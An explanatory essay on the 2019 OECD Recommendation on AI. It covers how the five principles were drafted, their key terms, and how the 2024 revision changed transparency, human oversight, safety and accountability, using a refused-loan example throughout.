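# The five values-based principles of the 2019 OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence

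## Who wrote the principles, and what did they mean by "trustworthy AI"?

The OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence is an agreement among governments on how people and organisations should build and use AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based forum whose member states compare policies and set common standards, adopted it on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD (2019) announced 42 signatories that day: its 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The agreement centres on five principles, together about a page long, for what the governments call "trustworthy AI".

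Like every OECD Recommendation, this one is not legally binding. (The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, can also adopt Decisions, which bind every member that has not abstained.) Signatories, called "Adherents", take on a political obligation. In a note to an early edition of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the OECD wrote that Recommendations have "great moral force", that Adherents were expected to "do their utmost", and that members who do not intend to do so usually abstain. In the current edition, the OECD refers to "a political commitment" and an expectation that Adherents "will do their best". The note covers all OECD instruments, so the milder wording is not specific to AI.

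Nobody can take a government to court for ignoring the principles. For follow-up, the Council told the OECD's digital policy committee, a body of government delegates, to monitor what Adherents did and report back within five years. The OECD (2021) itself called the principles "soft law" and "a high-level aspiration". It argued that soft law should still be taken seriously, saying that its privacy guidelines, which are also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia.

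The Recommendation opens with a preamble and definitions, followed by the five principles. The first concerns inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and the second concerns human-centred values and fairness. The third covers transparency and explainability, the fourth covers robustness, security and safety, and the fifth covers accountability. The Council recommends these principles to Adherents and also "calls on" everyone who builds or runs AI to apply them. The second half contains five recommendations for governments alone, on research, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. Companies are not parties to the Recommendation, so the principles don't bind them until a government writes those principles into a law or a contract.

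The 2019 Recommendation defines three terms that determine who is responsible for what, and to whom. An AI system is a machine-based system that serves "human-defined objectives" by making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with varying degrees of autonomy. AI actors are "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", which runs from planning and data collection through testing, deployment and operation to retirement. They include organisations that only deploy or operate a system. Stakeholders are all those "involved in, or affected by, AI systems, directly or indirectly", a group that includes all AI actors but consists mostly of people and organisations that are not actors. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model and uses it to turn down an applicant, the developer and the bank are both AI actors, while the applicant is only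 a stakeholder.

On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced the definition of an AI system. It dropped the condition that humans define the objectives and added "content" to the outputs, so that the definition clearly covers generative AI. On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the principles, mainly to deal with disinformation, misuse and systems that behave in undesired ways, and moved the duties on record-keeping and risk management into the accountability principle.

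### From expert group to ministers

On a panel transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019* (2019), Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the OECD, traced the project to a 2016 G7 meeting in Japan. Japan had brought a draft list of eight principles to that meeting: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister on the same panel, compared the list with the OECD's final text and called the list "not bad for the first trial". Four of the eight words reappear in the OECD's headings. Privacy moved into the body of the second principle, and controllability is no longer a separate principle.

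In May 2018 the digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group that would "scope principles to foster trust in and adoption of AI". The committee already had a Council Recommendation in view for 2019. Governments had therefore fixed both the purpose and the legal form before any expert sat down. The resulting AI Group of Experts at the OECD, or AIGO, met four times: in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. (The OECD later gave the same abbreviation to a permanent working party, created in 2022, which had no part in the 2019 drafting.)

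National delegations and the OECD's standing advisory committees nominated most of the members, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report by the trade unions' advisory committee (TUAC) on the first meeting. The OECD's published list of participants has 55 names, divided as follows.

| Delegation | Members | Among them |
|---|---|---|
| 23 countries | 31 | Ministry officials, regulators, some academics |
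| European Commission | 2 | Policy staff |
| Business advisory committee | 4 | IBM, Microsoft |
| Trade union advisory committee | 2 | UNI Global Union |
| Civil society advisory council | 2 | Electronic Privacy Information Center |
| Internet technical advisory committee | 1 | The engineering association IEEE |
| Invited experts | 13 | OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT, Harvard, UNESCO |

Countries thus supplied 56% of the group. In *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison for the Centre for European Policy, Gasparotti (2019) counted 56 members and put the government share at 46%. Much of the gap arises because Gasparotti sorted people by employer instead of by delegation, and several countries sent academics, including Japan, whose two members were both professors. Governments were the largest bloc on either count. The group's chair, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki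 Min, also chaired the committee that would receive its work.

Only 20 of the 36 OECD members had a delegate listed in AIGO, and the six non-members that signed in May 2019 had none. More than half of the 42 signatories therefore had no delegate in the group, and any influence they had on the wording came later. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates took part in the group but did not sign in May 2019.

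The OECD's digital policy committee then used AIGO's final document to develop a draft Recommendation, consulting other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019. Ministers adopted the text in May. Perset said that the process had been open to many kinds of participant but that the outcome was "an intergovernmental agreement".

Sources describe the experts' task differently, and it is hard to establish how much of their work survived the committee. The OECD's five-year review (2024) says the expert group "led" the work, but the abstract of AIGO's own paper, *Scoping the OECD AI principles*, says only that the group's work "informed" the draft. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes the task as "a scoping proposal", while the World Privacy Forum, whose director sat in the group, describes it as "an initial draft" in *OECD Committee on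 Digital Economic Policy meeting, WPF delegate* (2019). Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two people in AIGO, says in *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* that the experts made proposals, which the OECD then reviewed and developed. These accounts are compatible if the experts wrote the first text and government delegates wrote the final one.

The evidence of expert authorship is strongest for the definitions. AIGO had one subgroup on what AI is and another on the system lifecycle, and its paper presents an agreed account of both. The evidence is much weaker for the principles. In its official history of the drafting, the OECD attributes no clause to any delegation and lists none of the changes that the committee made. The OECD did not publish the AIGO paper until 15 November 2019, six months after the Recommendation.

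Participants' own accounts are of limited help. The unions went into the first meeting wanting "human-in-command" requirements, a right of explanation, and a rule that AI must never be "humanised". The 2019 text mentions a "capacity for human determination" and "internationally recognised labour rights", but nothing about humanising machines. The two phrases can't safely be credited to the unions, since human control had been on Japan's list since 2016. In its adoption-day notice, *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) credited civil society groups with "a key role". Peter Robinson of USCIB, an American business association, welcomed the safeguards for human-centred values as perhaps the most important feature. Approval from both sides suggests that each found the text acceptable, but it is poor evidence of who wrote what.

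American officials made the clearest statements of a national position, all at adoption or afterwards. In the National Observer's *42 countries adopt principles artificial intelligence* (2019), the OECD director Andrew Wyckoff recalled that the United States had wanted a path "more in line with the OECD and our values", and officials said the country was among the signatories keen to reinforce democratic values centred on human rights. At the Internet Governance Forum that November, Robert Strayer of the State Department openly contrasted the principles with China's use of facial recognition to pick out people for detention in camps.

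The other American theme was continuity with policy at home. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Fiona Alexander (2019), a Commerce Department official who had sat in AIGO, presented the agreement as aligned with the President's executive order on AI. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, made the same point in MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI*. The emphasis on values was fairly new. Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at Berkeley, noted in The Hill's *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles* that the Trump administration had been relatively quiet on the ethics of AI until February 2019. Washington could sign a text that set democracies apart from China and overlapped with its existing programme. None of these officials said which words the US delegates asked for.

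### Trust, adoption and human rights

In the preamble, the governments give a largely economic reason why trust matters to them. They call trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and say that how widely people take up AI depends in large part on how trustworthy the systems are. They want a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and they hope to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace", meaning something firms compete on, as they do on price. The idea is that customers will prefer systems they have reason to trust, so suppliers will invest in being trustworthy.

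The preamble, however, moves between trust and trustworthiness without distinguishing them. Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is whatever justifies it. People may trust a bad system because of good advertising, or be suspicious of a sound one. If adoption were the only aim, trust would be enough, regardless of how a company gained it.

The market mechanism also has a gap, because it works for buyers who can judge what they are buying, and many of the people the Recommendation counts as stakeholders buy nothing. An applicant refused a loan did not choose the bank's model and cannot take the scoring elsewhere. People in that position must rely on the other strand of the preamble, which concerns rights that hold whether or not respecting them helps sales. There the governments invoke the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, acknowledge that AI has implications for democracy, privacy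 and equality, and point out that existing law on human rights, data protection and consumer protection already applies to AI.

The governments called the five principles "complementary" and asked readers to consider them "as a whole". They did not say which strand prevails when the two conflict, leaving that decision to whoever applies the principles. This may well be what allowed 42 countries to sign, though the public record of the drafting does not show whether it was.

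### A term without a definition

The 2019 list of definitions does not include "trustworthy AI", despite the term's importance. The phrase was already in use in Brussels, where the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018, between AIGO's second and third meetings. Two Commission officials were members of AIGO. Gasparotti took the presence of the Commission, the IEEE and UNESCO as a sign that the OECD was aligning its principles with those of its partners. That is plausible, but the overlap in membership does not prove that AIGO borrowed the term.

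The EU group published its final guidelines, a 38-page document, on 8 April 2019 and, unlike the OECD, explained at length what it meant by "trustworthy AI". Such AI is lawful, meaning it complies with the applicable law; ethical, meaning it adheres to ethical principles and values; and robust, meaning its use causes no unintentional harm. From this definition the group derived four ethical principles, then seven requirements, then a questionnaire developers could use to check their own products. Gasparotti found no major provision on which the EU and OECD texts differ and could fit all seven EU requirements under the OECD's five principles. Gasparotti considered the EU version easier to apply, though still vague.

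The EU group treated its seven requirements as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy AI. Gasparotti read the OECD text, by contrast, as equating trustworthy AI with AI that complies with its principles.

The OECD later confirmed that reading in *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021), where a box headed "What is trustworthy AI?" defines the term as "AI systems that embody the OECD AI Principles". This is a legitimate definition, but it makes any system that embodies the five principles trustworthy by definition, so nobody can ask whether the principles are enough. The paper is also not quite consistent about what the principles amount to. In its introduction, trustworthy systems "benefit people and planet", but the explanation in the box covers only rights, privacy, fairness, transparency, safety and accountable actors. A system that met those conditions but benefited no one would count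 as trustworthy under the box's wording but not the introduction's.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI". Criticising the EU text, he argued that only people and institutions can be trustworthy, not machines. On this view, trusting involves more than expecting something to work. Passengers rely on a lift, but they trust the engineer who certified it because the engineer, unlike the lift, took on a responsibility, could betray it, and would deserve blame for doing so. If that is right, "trustworthy AI" is at best a loose way of saying "reliable AI", and at worst it draws attention away from the people who ought to answer for the system.

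The OECD text can fairly be defended, because its full heading is "Principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", and stewardship is something people do. In the 2019 text, the first principle addresses stakeholders, while the second, third and fifth address AI actors. Only the opening clause of the fourth describes what AI systems themselves should be, and the next clause sets out what AI actors should do "to this end". Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, an AIGO member, said the process was unusual because it gave responsibilities to those who deploy and operate AI as well as to the company that supplies the technology. The EU group could make a similar defence, since its idea of trustworthiness also included the processes and actors around a system.

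The reply works for the duties but less well for the label "trustworthy AI". The preamble still describes the "AI systems" as trustworthy, and a firm that competes on trustworthiness will naturally apply the word to its product. The 2024 revision also weakened the reply a little. Ministers added two clauses to the safety principle stating that "mechanisms" should be in place, in one case to override or shut down a harmful system and in the other to protect the integrity of information. Neither clause names anyone who must provide them. The responsible party appears only in the fifth principle, which makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other four.

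## What do the principles on well-being and human-centred values ask for?

People can hold AI actors accountable for following the first two principles only if they can tell when those actors have not followed them. Principle 1.1 lists good outcomes, and it is hard to say what failing to follow it would look like. Principle 1.2 contains a recognisable duty to respect human rights and a request for safeguards, though the strength of that request depends on a few words.

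### Well-being

Under principle 1.1 of the OECD's 2019 text, stakeholders should take an active part in the "responsible stewardship" of AI, "in pursuit of beneficial outcomes for people and the planet". Examples of these outcomes are augmenting human capabilities, enhancing creativity, increasing the inclusion of underrepresented populations, reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments. They are meant to lead to inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.

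Governments probably chose the word "stakeholders", which includes the people AI affects, because they wanted those people to have a say. This fits the preamble's phrase about "empowering stakeholders to engage". The word is still an odd choice, because read literally it means that the applicant whom the bank's model turned down should help to steward the model. In its 2024 report to Council, the OECD listed public consultations on AI in Canada, Chile and Scotland under this principle, but the sentence contains no instruction for the bank to consult anyone.

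A breach of this principle would be hard to show. Suppose a warehouse company installs scheduling software that raises output and cuts the earnings of its worst-paid staff. Their union could point to the aim of reducing inequalities. The company could reply that the software augments its managers' capabilities, which is also on the list, and that "such as" makes every item an example. It could add that acting "in pursuit of" good outcomes does not mean achieving them. The governments set no baseline for inequality and did not divide the work among stakeholders. The union would have a clear case only against a company that sought no benefit for anybody, and few companies would describe a product that way. The fifth principle makes AI actors accountable for this one too, but that helps little because this one does not make clear what they have to do.

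The word "augmenting" also does not rule out replacing people. Clarke (2019), an Australian consultant and visiting professor, compared the OECD text with 50 principles consolidated from earlier documents. Clarke matched "augmenting human capabilities" to a principle that designers should make AI an aid to people. Clarke found no counterpart in the OECD text for the next principle, which opposes designing systems to replace people unless the systems are demonstrably more capable. The OECD's later *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which is voluntary, goes further and encourages companies to favour applications that supplement human work "rather than automate it away".

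Principle 1.1 works better as an agenda for governments. By January 2024 the OECD's policy database held more than 300 national initiatives related to it, including a French scheme to help small firms adopt AI and a Portuguese project against illegal fishing. The OECD concluded that Adherents were making progress. However, governments report these initiatives themselves, and the count does not show whether the initiatives reduced inequality or improved any natural environment.

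### Human rights and other values

Principle 1.2 addresses AI actors, not stakeholders at large. Under part (a) of the OECD's 2019 text, they should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" throughout the AI system's lifecycle. An open-ended list of examples includes freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy, data protection, equal treatment, diversity, fairness, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights.

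Some items on this list, such as data protection and non-discrimination, have a detailed legal meaning in many countries. Others, such as social justice, are political ideals on which governments differ. The equally official French version, the OECD's *Recommandation du Conseil sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019), introduces the list with "ces droits et valeurs" ("these rights and values"), so the governments were not calling every item a right.

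Even for the items that are rights, "respect" means something different for a company than for a state. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them. A state must keep its own officials from violating rights and protect people against abuses by others, usually through legislation and courts. Companies are not parties to the treaties, so if a company's hiring software rejects older applicants, they would normally sue under national discrimination law. The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under this standard, companies should avoid infringing rights and deal with harm they are involved in, but it creates no new legal obligations.

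The term "AI actor" covers both a police force that runs facial recognition and the company that built the system. "Should respect" is weaker than what treaties already require of the police as part of the state, while for the company it repeats a voluntary standard. The governments acknowledged this difference only in their general call on AI actors to apply the principles "according to their respective roles".

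The OECD connects principle 1.2 with human rights impact assessments and due diligence on its website, and its 2026 guidance sets out six steps for companies. A company should adopt a policy, identify actual and potential harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate what it has done, and help provide a remedy where appropriate. The steps cover harm that a company causes, contributes to, or is directly linked to through a business relationship, so the maker of the facial recognition system would have to look at what the police do with it. OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations, complained that the guidance does not draw attention to governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. This is a serious gap for a principle about human rights, because governments have the strictest duties and often the most power to do harm.

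The principle also provides no rule for resolving conflicts between the listed values. A lender that wants to check whether its model treats ethnic groups equally may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which it has privacy reasons not to collect. Speakers on a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #38 Harnessing AI innovation while respecting privacy rights* found such balancing hard, particularly with human rights that "cannot be traded off". That phrase fits some rights, such as freedom from torture, to which human rights law allows no exceptions. But the law lets states restrict others, including privacy, when the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

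The governments could have adapted the proportionality test for AI actors. Clarke's list included a version of it, that any interference with rights should be no greater than is justified, but Clarke found no equivalent in the OECD text. The duty to respect human rights may already imply the test for conflicts between privacy and equality, but human rights law has no comparable test for diversity or social justice.

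### Human determination

Under part (b), AI actors should pursue the aims of part (a) through "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context and to the "state of art". The OECD's website explains human determination as a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who takes part in a decision before it takes effect.

Clarke, writing four days after the adoption, thought that the wording required much less than another of the 50 principles, that people should review a system's inferences and decisions before anyone acts on them. Clarke objected that the clause requires only the capacity for review, not actual review; that human determination appears only as an example, so it is arguably a suggestion; and that the reference to the state of the art excuses organisations whenever the technology is inadequate.

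Clarke is right about "capacity". A bank could give its staff the power to overturn the model's refusals, and they might never use it. But Clarke replaced "determination" with the weaker word "review". To determine a case is to decide it, so someone must be able to settle the matter. A clerk who could only attach a comment to the file would not be enough. The OECD's French text supports this reading, because its example is "l'attribution de la capacité de décision finale à l'homme" (giving humans the capacity to make the final decision). Still, this is only a capacity, so humans don't have to decide every case.

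The second objection holds for human determination but not for safeguards in general. An AI actor may choose a different safeguard, but it should have some, and "to this end" means that its safeguards should support respect for rights. A bank that let nobody reverse a refusal would need to show how else it protected applicants.

The third is the least convincing when applied to a bank, which needs no technical advance to let a loan officer reverse a refusal. It is stronger for systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene, or whose outputs nobody can check, because the clause does not require an organisation to hold such a system back. The organisation can do what is currently possible and go ahead. Clarke also doubted whether "mechanisms and safeguards" covered avoiding, preventing and mitigating harm, but a duty to respect rights throughout the lifecycle seems to include at least prevention.

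Civil society groups had already proposed a stronger version. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from a coalition that EPIC had set up, include a "Right to Human Determination", which gives everyone the right to "a final determination made by a person". EPIC (2018) reported that its president, Marc Rotenberg, had urged OECD countries to endorse these guidelines. In March 2019, while government delegates were still working on the draft, EPIC (2019) noted that the OECD's civil society advisory council had promoted them too. The shared phrase and the timing make it plausible, but do not prove, that the governments borrowed the phrase from the guidelines. If they did, they turned an individual right into a capacity that AI actors might provide, and kept the word "final" only in French.

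Even that stronger version did not require a human decision every time. In its explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice accepted that it is impractical for a person to decide each action of a self-driving car. In that case, the right requires a person to assess the outcome when the system fails. Clarke's stricter benchmark required review before action, which, taken literally, would rule out automatic emergency braking. The better criticism of principle 1.2 is that it gives the affected person no right to ask for a human decision at any stage.

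### The 2024 revision

Ministers changed both principles in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Place | 2019 text | 2024 text | New duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Sustainable development and well-being | Adds "environmental sustainability" | No |
| 1.2, heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | Names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy | No |
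| 1.2(a) | No mention of false information | Adds "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" | Yes |
| 1.2(b) | "Human determination" | "Human agency and oversight" | No; wider scope, weaker on who decides |
| 1.2(b) | No mention of misuse | Adds misuse and uses outside the intended purpose | Partly |

In its 2024 report, the OECD justified the environmental addition by citing the subject's growing importance, and discussed the energy, water, emissions and waste involved in computing. It fairly called the addition "minor", since the 2019 text already listed protecting natural environments. The OECD also suggested that the principle could be read as endorsing energy-efficient AI, but the adopted wording only presents the environment as something to benefit through AI and doesn't call for limits on what AI itself consumes.

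The new heading of principle 1.2 adds no duty either, because everything in it was already in the body of the principle. The OECD changed the heading to reflect the text better, and it singled out privacy as one of the main risks of generative AI.

The words on false information add to the principle, even though ministers introduced them with "This also includes", as if they were spelling out an existing duty. Respecting rights mostly means not violating them, whereas "addressing" disinformation means acting against it, including when somebody else wrote it and a company's system merely spread it. The OECD cited the realism of synthetic content and the threat to democratic processes, public debate and markets. Few companies would have inferred from the 2019 text that they should act against other people's falsehoods, although one could argue that respect for democratic values already covered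 this.

Ministers did not define misinformation or disinformation, or say who decides what is false. Governments are AI actors too, and could use the clause as a pretext for censorship. AI actors must therefore act "while respecting freedom of expression" and other rights that international law protects. This condition, the closest the principle comes to a rule for conflicts, limits how AI actors may fight disinformation but does not specify how much false content a company should tolerate.

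The change from "human determination" to "human agency and oversight" is harder to assess, and the OECD's report does not explain why the old phrase was dropped. The new phrase is the name of the first of the EU expert group's seven requirements. Oversight covers more than individual decisions, since a person can monitor a system that writes text or controls a machine. But someone can oversee a process without making the final decision. This loss is clearest in the OECD's *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), which replaces the final decision with a capacity for human "intervention" and "surveillance". The safeguard also keeps the three features that Clarke criticised, since it is still a capacity, still an example, and still tied to the state of the art.

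In 2019 the safety principle already said that systems should function appropriately under foreseeable misuse. Under the addition on misuse, AI actors should now also have safeguards for human rights and democratic values when others misuse a system, and this clause is not limited to foreseeable misuse. The OECD pointed out that people can repurpose adaptable systems, exploit them for cyber-attacks or misuse them by mistake.

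Data protection authorities have read the revised clause more strictly than its wording requires. In the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), they cited the Recommendation as recognising that organisations should implement safeguards "including human oversight", leaving out both "such as" and "capacity for". For oversight to be meaningful, they said, the overseer needs the authority to disagree without fear of repercussions, relevant expertise, enough time and a reasonable workload, and must be able to intervene before the decision causes harm. A bank that gave its loan officers a few seconds per file would not meet these conditions, but it could still say that it had a "capacity" for oversight. Where a system makes too many decisions for anyone to monitor each one, the authorities suggested checking samples. They also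 proposed inserting deliberately wrong decisions to see whether overseers catch them.

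## What do the principles on transparency, safety and accountability ask for?

Principle 1.3 concerns information about what lies behind an AI system's decisions. If a model refuses a loan, for example, both the applicant who wants the refusal overturned and the loan officer who can overturn it need this information. Principle 1.4 concerns the safety of the system, and principle 1.5 concerns who is accountable for both. Ministers revised all three principles in 2024.

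### Transparency and explainability

Transparency means disclosing that an organisation uses AI, and how. Explainability is narrower. *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI website, uses the term for whether a person can understand an algorithm's outcomes. A bank can provide either without the other. It could announce that a model trained on ten years of repayments scores every application, yet be unable to tell an applicant why their score was low. Or it could give the applicant good reasons without disclosing that software had produced them.

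Policymakers and engineers use "transparency" differently, according to the OECD's *Public policy considerations* (2019), a chapter on the issues behind the principles. Policymakers want to know how a decision is made, who takes part and which factors are considered. Engineers mean that people can understand how a system was built, trained and deployed. They don't usually mean publishing code or datasets, which could expose trade secrets or personal data and often wouldn't help anyone understand the system.

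Under principle 1.3, AI actors should provide "meaningful information" for four purposes. One is to foster a general understanding of AI systems, including, since 2024, their "capabilities and limitations". The bank might therefore add that its model predicts poorly for people with short credit histories.

Under the transparency principle, AI actors should also make stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI, "including in the workplace". Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* attributes this to a concern that dealing with AI increasingly resembles dealing with a person. That concern fits a chatbot better than a scoring model. Someone who applies to a bank through a web form never knowingly meets the model, so the bank could argue that there was no "interaction" to disclose. Governments seem to read the word more broadly. In its 2024 report to Council, the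 OECD listed under this principle an Ontario law that makes employers tell staff about electronic monitoring, even though monitored employees don't converse with the software.

The remaining purposes are to let people understand a result and to let those it harms challenge it. Ministers changed these two clauses the most.

### A refused loan under both texts

*What explainable AI is, why it matters*, another article on the OECD's AI website, uses the stock example of a refused loan to argue that explanations guard against biased or arbitrary decisions. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 52, and the bank refuses everyone below 60. High debt relative to income and three late payments lowered the score, but the late payments were made by someone else with the same name, whose file a credit bureau had merged with the applicant's.

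Under the OECD's 2019 text, the bank should let the applicant challenge the refusal based on "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind it. So the bank should mention the debt and the late payments, and say roughly how they affected the decision. The applicant would see at once that the record of late payments was wrong.

In 2024 ministers moved the plain information to the clause on understanding, as the table sets out.

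| | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get plain information | People adversely affected | Everyone affected |
| Subject of the information | Factors and logic | Data sources, factors, processes "and/or" logic |
| Purpose | Challenging the result | Understanding the result |
| Limits | Context, state of the art | The same, plus "where feasible and useful" |
| Basis for a challenge | The plain information | Unspecified information that enables a challenge |

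The mention of data sources is an improvement. If the bank names the credit bureau, the applicant can have a mistake in the file corrected there before it leads another lender to reject them. But "and/or" might let the bank name the source and leave out the logic. The bank may also decide that an explanation isn't feasible or useful, and ministers did not specify who it has to be useful to.

Whether the applicant is worse off overall depends on the clause on challenges, which ministers did not qualify with "where feasible and useful". That clause could require only a reference number and an address for complaints, or it could require the bank to provide whatever a person needs to dispute the result, even if the bank finds a full explanation impractical. The second reading fits the word "enable" better, because nobody can dispute a letter that says only that an application "did not meet our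 criteria". In 2019 the applicant did not need this argument, because the clause itself mentioned the factors and the logic.

The OECD's report gave no reason for the new limit and described the changes to this principle only as "clarifications". The changes are easy to misread. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reports that plain information is now meant to help people challenge an AI system's output instead of understand it, but its purpose changed from challenging to understanding.

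Ministers also replaced "outcome" with "output". In the example, the outcome is the refusal, but the model's output is the score of 52. The bank chose the cut-off of 60, so on a strict reading the bank need not explain that cut-off. The change makes no difference if the system itself issues the refusal, because the Recommendation counts decisions as outputs.

What would a good explanation contain? Drawing on a Harvard working group, the OECD chapter lists three questions and suggests that answering one is generally enough:

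- What were the main factors?
- Did a particular factor decide the result?
- Why did two similar cases end differently?

These questions suit different complaints, however. A list of factors would expose the merged file, but an applicant who suspects discrimination would learn more from a comparison with a similar person who got the loan. If the bank chooses which question to answer, it can choose one that doesn't reveal the problem.

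The chapter also helps explain why governments might want a feasibility limit. Developers usually have to plan for explanations when they design a system, and adding them later can mean rebuilding it. Small firms find the cost hardest to bear. A model simple enough to explain may also be less accurate, and the OECD thought the right balance between simplicity and accuracy depended on the use. It suggested that predicting whether offenders will reoffend may require simple models whose errors people can detect, while more opaque models may be acceptable for climate prediction.

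Statistics can sometimes replace explanations. A bank could compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances and find a bias that no single refusal would reveal. But this would not help the applicant with the merged file, whose problem is in a single record.

### Robustness, security and safety

Under principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lifecycle. The OECD's web page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* explains robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital attacks. Security, which it does not define separately, mainly means protection against such attacks. Safe systems pose no "unreasonable" safety risk.

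An example in the OECD chapter shows how robustness, security and safety are connected. Researchers made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with close to 100% confidence. A sticker designed in a similar way could make a self-driving car read a stop sign as a "yield" sign. The car's lack of robustness would be a security flaw that an attacker could use to endanger everyone at the junction.

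Systems should stay safe under "foreseeable use or misuse" as well as normal use. A driver who answers email while a driver-assistance system steers is misusing it, but carmakers know that people do this. So a warning in the manual would not be enough if the car became unreasonably dangerous whenever drivers ignored it.

"Unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable, as it must be, because a ban on all risk would rule out cars with or without AI. According to the OECD's web page, consumer protection and similar laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and governments must determine how far those laws apply to AI. The OECD therefore doesn't have to invent a standard, but the existing laws don't fit AI perfectly. According to the chapter, product safety rules tend to cover finished hardware, while some AI software keeps changing after the sale. The words "throughout their entire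 lifecycle" extend the duty to those later changes but don't define how much risk is unreasonable.

The chapter also warns against judging each use in isolation. If lenders, insurers and background-check firms all rely on the same few tools, a single error can cause the same person to be refused repeatedly. It is doubtful whether "safety risk" covers this harm, even with the 2024 addition of "security risks". The harm fits better under the duty of risk management, now in principle 1.5.

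### Overriding a system, and protecting information

Ministers added a clause in 2024 for systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate, so that such systems "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". In its report, the OECD linked the proposal to discussions about humans losing control over AI, a key topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

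The clause also covers undesired behaviour that nobody expects to cause harm, so a bank should be able to correct a model that starts giving erratic scores. The OECD's proposal did not contain the word "safely". Ministers may have added it because an abrupt shutdown can itself cause damage, for instance when a system is steering a vehicle.

The clause offers less protection against an actual loss of control. It calls for the ability to intervene, whereas The Public Voice's 2018 guidelines included a duty to terminate a system. The OECD's summary of the revision describes systems being overridden, repaired or retired "by human interaction", but the clause does not include those words, so an automatic cut-off could satisfy it. A developer who has released a model for anyone to download can't decommission the copies. Because the clause says "as appropriate", it is unclear whether that developer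 has failed to meet the request or was never subject to it.

The other new clause calls for mechanisms, "where technically feasible", to "bolster information integrity" while respecting freedom of expression. Labels on synthetic images would be one such mechanism. The OECD's report explains information integrity in terms of people's ability to obtain "accurate, evidence-based, and plural information sources". Giardini and Fritz count three new provisions in the whole revision. This one and the addition to principle 1.2 both concern false information.

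The two overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that gave millions of people only one account of a dispute, even an accurate one, would spread no falsehood but could still make their sources less plural. This clause is therefore potentially broader, but it is also vaguer, because "bolster" has no threshold comparable to unreasonable risk.

### Accountability

In 2019 principle 1.5 was a single sentence: AI actors should be accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other four principles. On its web page *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, the OECD explains why it preferred "accountability" to "liability" and "responsibility". Accountability implies an ethical or other expectation that guides people's conduct and allows them to give reasons for what they did. After a bad result, it also implies acting to get a better one in future. Liability generally refers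 to adverse legal consequences, and responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome.

In the case of the merged credit file, the bureau is causally responsible because it made the error. The bank is accountable for relying on the file, and should be able to show why it trusted the bureau's data and what it will now check. National law decides whether either is liable to pay the applicant. The bank could meet the OECD's description of accountability by treating later applicants better, and the principle provides no complaints procedure for this applicant.

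The governments also did not say to whom AI actors are accountable. The OECD's page mentions documenting key decisions and "conducting or allowing auditing where justified", which suggests that they answer to auditors or regulators, but the principle itself does not mention audits.

Ministers expanded the principle in 2024 by moving two duties into it from principle 1.4. The first is traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that people can analyse a system's outputs and answer questions about them. The OECD's page on principle 1.4 still discusses traceability and distinguishes it from explainability. Traceability focuses on keeping records about the data, such as where they came from and how they were cleaned, but not necessarily the data themselves. For example, an explanation would tell the applicant that late payments lowered the score, while good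 records would help an investigator find out how another person's payments got into the file.

The other duty is to manage risk systematically at each phase of the lifecycle. The OECD chapter describes a process in which an organisation defines what the system is for, identifies whom it affects, assesses the benefits and risks for them, chooses measures in proportion to the risk, applies them, and monitors the results. The bank might find at the assessment stage that people with common names are more likely to have merged files, and then have staff check their records before refusing them.

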